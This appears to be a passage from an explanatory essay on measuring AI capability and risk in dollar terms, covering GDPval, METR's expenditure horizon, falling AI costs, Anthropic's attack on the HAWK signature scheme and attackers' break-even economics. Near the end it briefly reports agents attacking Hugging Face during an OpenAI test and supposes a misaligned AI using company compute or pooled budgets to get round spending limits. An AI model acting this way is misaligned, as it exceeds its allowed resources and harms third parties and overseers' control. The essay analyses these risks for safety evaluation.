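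OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons, and GPT-5.4 did so in 83% in March 2026.

| Test | What people and AI have in common | What counts as success | What money is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
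| SWE-Lancer | A client's software job | Working code, or the same choice of proposal as the client's manager | Giving each job a price |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Work at least as good as the professional's | Showing that somebody paid for the work |
| GDPval | A request and reference material | Judges prefer the AI's work or call a tie | Choosing occupations by their total wages |

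The Remote Labor Index and GDPval are good evidence that AI can do more of the work people pay for. Neither gives a horizon, because each reports a success rate on a fixed mixture of jobs. The share of projects an AI completes can also differ greatly from the share of their total value. If nine projects pay $100 each and one pays $5,000, an AI that completes only the nine small ones has done 90% of the projects but earned about 15% of the money.

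A unit based on market prices would also shift as AI improved. Suppose an AI can just about do ten-hour jobs that pay $350 an hour, which puts its horizon at $3,500. Clients start using it, and competition pushes people's pay for the same work down to $175 an hour. The AI's horizon is now $1,750, although its abilities haven't changed. METR's human times also change when people get better tools, but a fall in pay alone doesn't reduce them.

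### When does an agent cost more than a person?

METR has also tried measuring progress in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which AI agents become more expensive than people. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast.

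METR first estimated what that progress had cost. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of work for each one-percent speed-up. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, a figure METR calls very uncertain.

Six AI models then worked on the task independently, starting from the contest's March 2026 record, which was already highly optimised. METR let them spend up to $10,000 on computing, but they made only small contributions.

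The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A cost per improvement includes that time, whereas METR's usual human times leave out failed attempts. This is an advantage for measuring research, since a large part of research is trying things that fail.

But the result depends heavily on whose pay METR uses. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals about 29 hours on average and cost about $630, or $22 an hour. At that rate, 16 hours of work would cost about $350 instead of roughly $2,500. An agent that achieves a one-percent speed-up for $1,000 would then be cheaper than the higher-paid workers but more expensive than the lower-paid ones, even though its ability is the same.

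### Did longer horizons come from higher spending?

A horizon in hours doesn't include what it cost to run the AI on its tasks. If developers had lengthened horizons mainly by letting models use more and more computing power, METR's chart could show abilities that few people could afford to use.

Toby Ord calculated an hourly cost for AI work by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% horizon by the number of hours the task takes a human. If a model with a two-hour horizon used $20 of computing on a two-hour task, its hourly cost would be $10, however quickly it finished. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that these costs were rising exponentially for the best models.

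*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* argues the opposite. It finds that a model costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks at the model's 50% horizon. That ratio hasn't risen from one leading model to the next, and it is no higher on the longer tasks that models complete than on the shorter ones.

The post's strongest evidence is that horizons still doubled about every three months in an analysis that capped AI spending on each task at one thirty-second of the human cost. Higher spending might lengthen horizons further, but it doesn't seem to have caused the trend.

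On these figures, cost is a weak barrier to misuse. A 40-hour task costs $6,000 with a person paid $150 an hour, and less than $190 with an AI at one thirty-second of the cost. If half of the AI's runs fail, the average cost of a success is still under $380, though spending more doesn't help on a task that the AI always fails.

### Spending on agents at OpenAI

Total bills can be very large even when each task costs little. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of coding-agent computing a day. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 153 hours of human work. OpenAI now tracks agent use relative to the cost of human labour.

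Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the API prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month. At that pace, use would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long.

Spending shows how much work a company gives its agents, but it doesn't measure what they achieve. The company pays for an agent that repeats the same failed experiment all night, just as it pays for one that makes a discovery. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) makes a similar point about running time. OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, but this doesn't mean that research became three times as fast.

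High spending still matters for autonomy risk, because a company that runs many agents gives them more chances to cause harm and its staff have more activity to monitor.

### A threshold in dollars drifts

AI costs also fall quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

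Suppose a company decides to add safeguards once an AI can do a harmful job for less than $10,000, and the job costs $1 million in computing today. If that cost fell at Epoch AI's average rate, it would drop below the threshold in just under two years, even if AI systems never became able to do harder jobs. The company would therefore have to keep revising the threshold if it wanted to track ability.

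For some kinds of risk, though, the drift is useful. One test in Anthropic's 2026 policy is whether its models could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost. If an AI could do the work today at 65 times the cost, a 13-fold fall in its cost over the next year would bring it to the threshold. The AI would be no better at research, but the company could afford to run far more of it, which could speed up research. Measuring tasks in human hours would not capture that change.

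### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published a case in which the AI cost is known but the human completion time isn't. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

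The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure that strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the attacker's work by about 18 billion billion.

The 60 hours are the model's own running time, so they can't go on METR's scale, which uses human completion time. The task has no human completion time because experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. What the AI spent is much easier to record. At $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay one expert for about four months, but it's unclear whether an expert would have found the attack in that time.

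AI cost can measure a task that no person has completed, but only once an AI has completed it, so evaluators can't use it to warn about tasks that no AI has managed yet. The first success may also have been lucky, in which case its cost could be far from what a typical attempt would need.

The $100,000 is much less informative as a measure of danger. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. If banks and governments had already been using HAWK, and a criminal had found the weakness and kept it secret, the discovery could have cost the same and done enormous damage.

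Discovering an attack also costs a different amount from using it. Once somebody publishes an attack, others can read about it for free, although carrying it out may still take a lot of computing. Finding the same weakness from scratch would probably get cheaper too. If Epoch AI's average rate applied to this kind of research, which nobody has established, the $100,000 would fall to about $7,700 after one year and $600 after two.

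### What attackers pay and what victims lose

For crimes committed for profit, the attacker's cost affects how many targets are worth attacking. If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, a criminal breaks even when a success brings in *C*/*p*. Take an attack that needs ten hours of work from a person paid $50 an hour and succeeds 2% of the time:

| Who carries out the attack | Cost per attempt | Gain needed to break even |
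|---|---|---|
| A person | $500 | $25,000 |
| An AI at 3% of the human cost | $15 | $750 |
| The same AI ability a year later, 13 times cheaper | $1.15 | about $58 |

The attack's human completion time and chance of success are the same in every row. But a criminal who once had to target businesses to make a profit could now profit from ordinary households. The calculation leaves out the risk of arrest and the cost of collecting the money, both of which could matter more than the cost of computing once it is this low. Still, it shows how AI could increase crime without becoming able to complete longer tasks.

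Cost is less useful for predicting what an attacker who isn't seeking profit will do. A government might spend millions to damage a rival's power grid. A misaligned AI might not pay for anything, because it could use its company's computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test used OpenAI's budget. An effort as expensive as the attack on HAWK would cost only a little more than four days of the largest individual bills that Udinmwen reports. A company could make such an effort harder by limiting each agent's spending, but only if agents can't pool their budgets or obtain computing elsewhere.

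The damage is closer to what people mean by risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. But damage depends on the target as well as the model. The same command can delete a worthless test file or a hospital's only copy of its patient records, in the same time and at the same cost. An attacker's profit can also be a poor guide to the damage. A criminal might demand $50,000 from the hospital in an attack that forces it to cancel operations for a week.

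Evaluators could price that week, but much of the price would come from contested judgements about the value of health and life. Permanent loss of human control over AI would be even harder to price, because no market exists for anything comparable. For such a threat, it is more useful to describe the harm directly and ask what an AI would have to do to cause it. Human time and AI cost can both help answer that question. A hospital would also need to know whether the AI could reach its records and whether the hospital had another copy of them.
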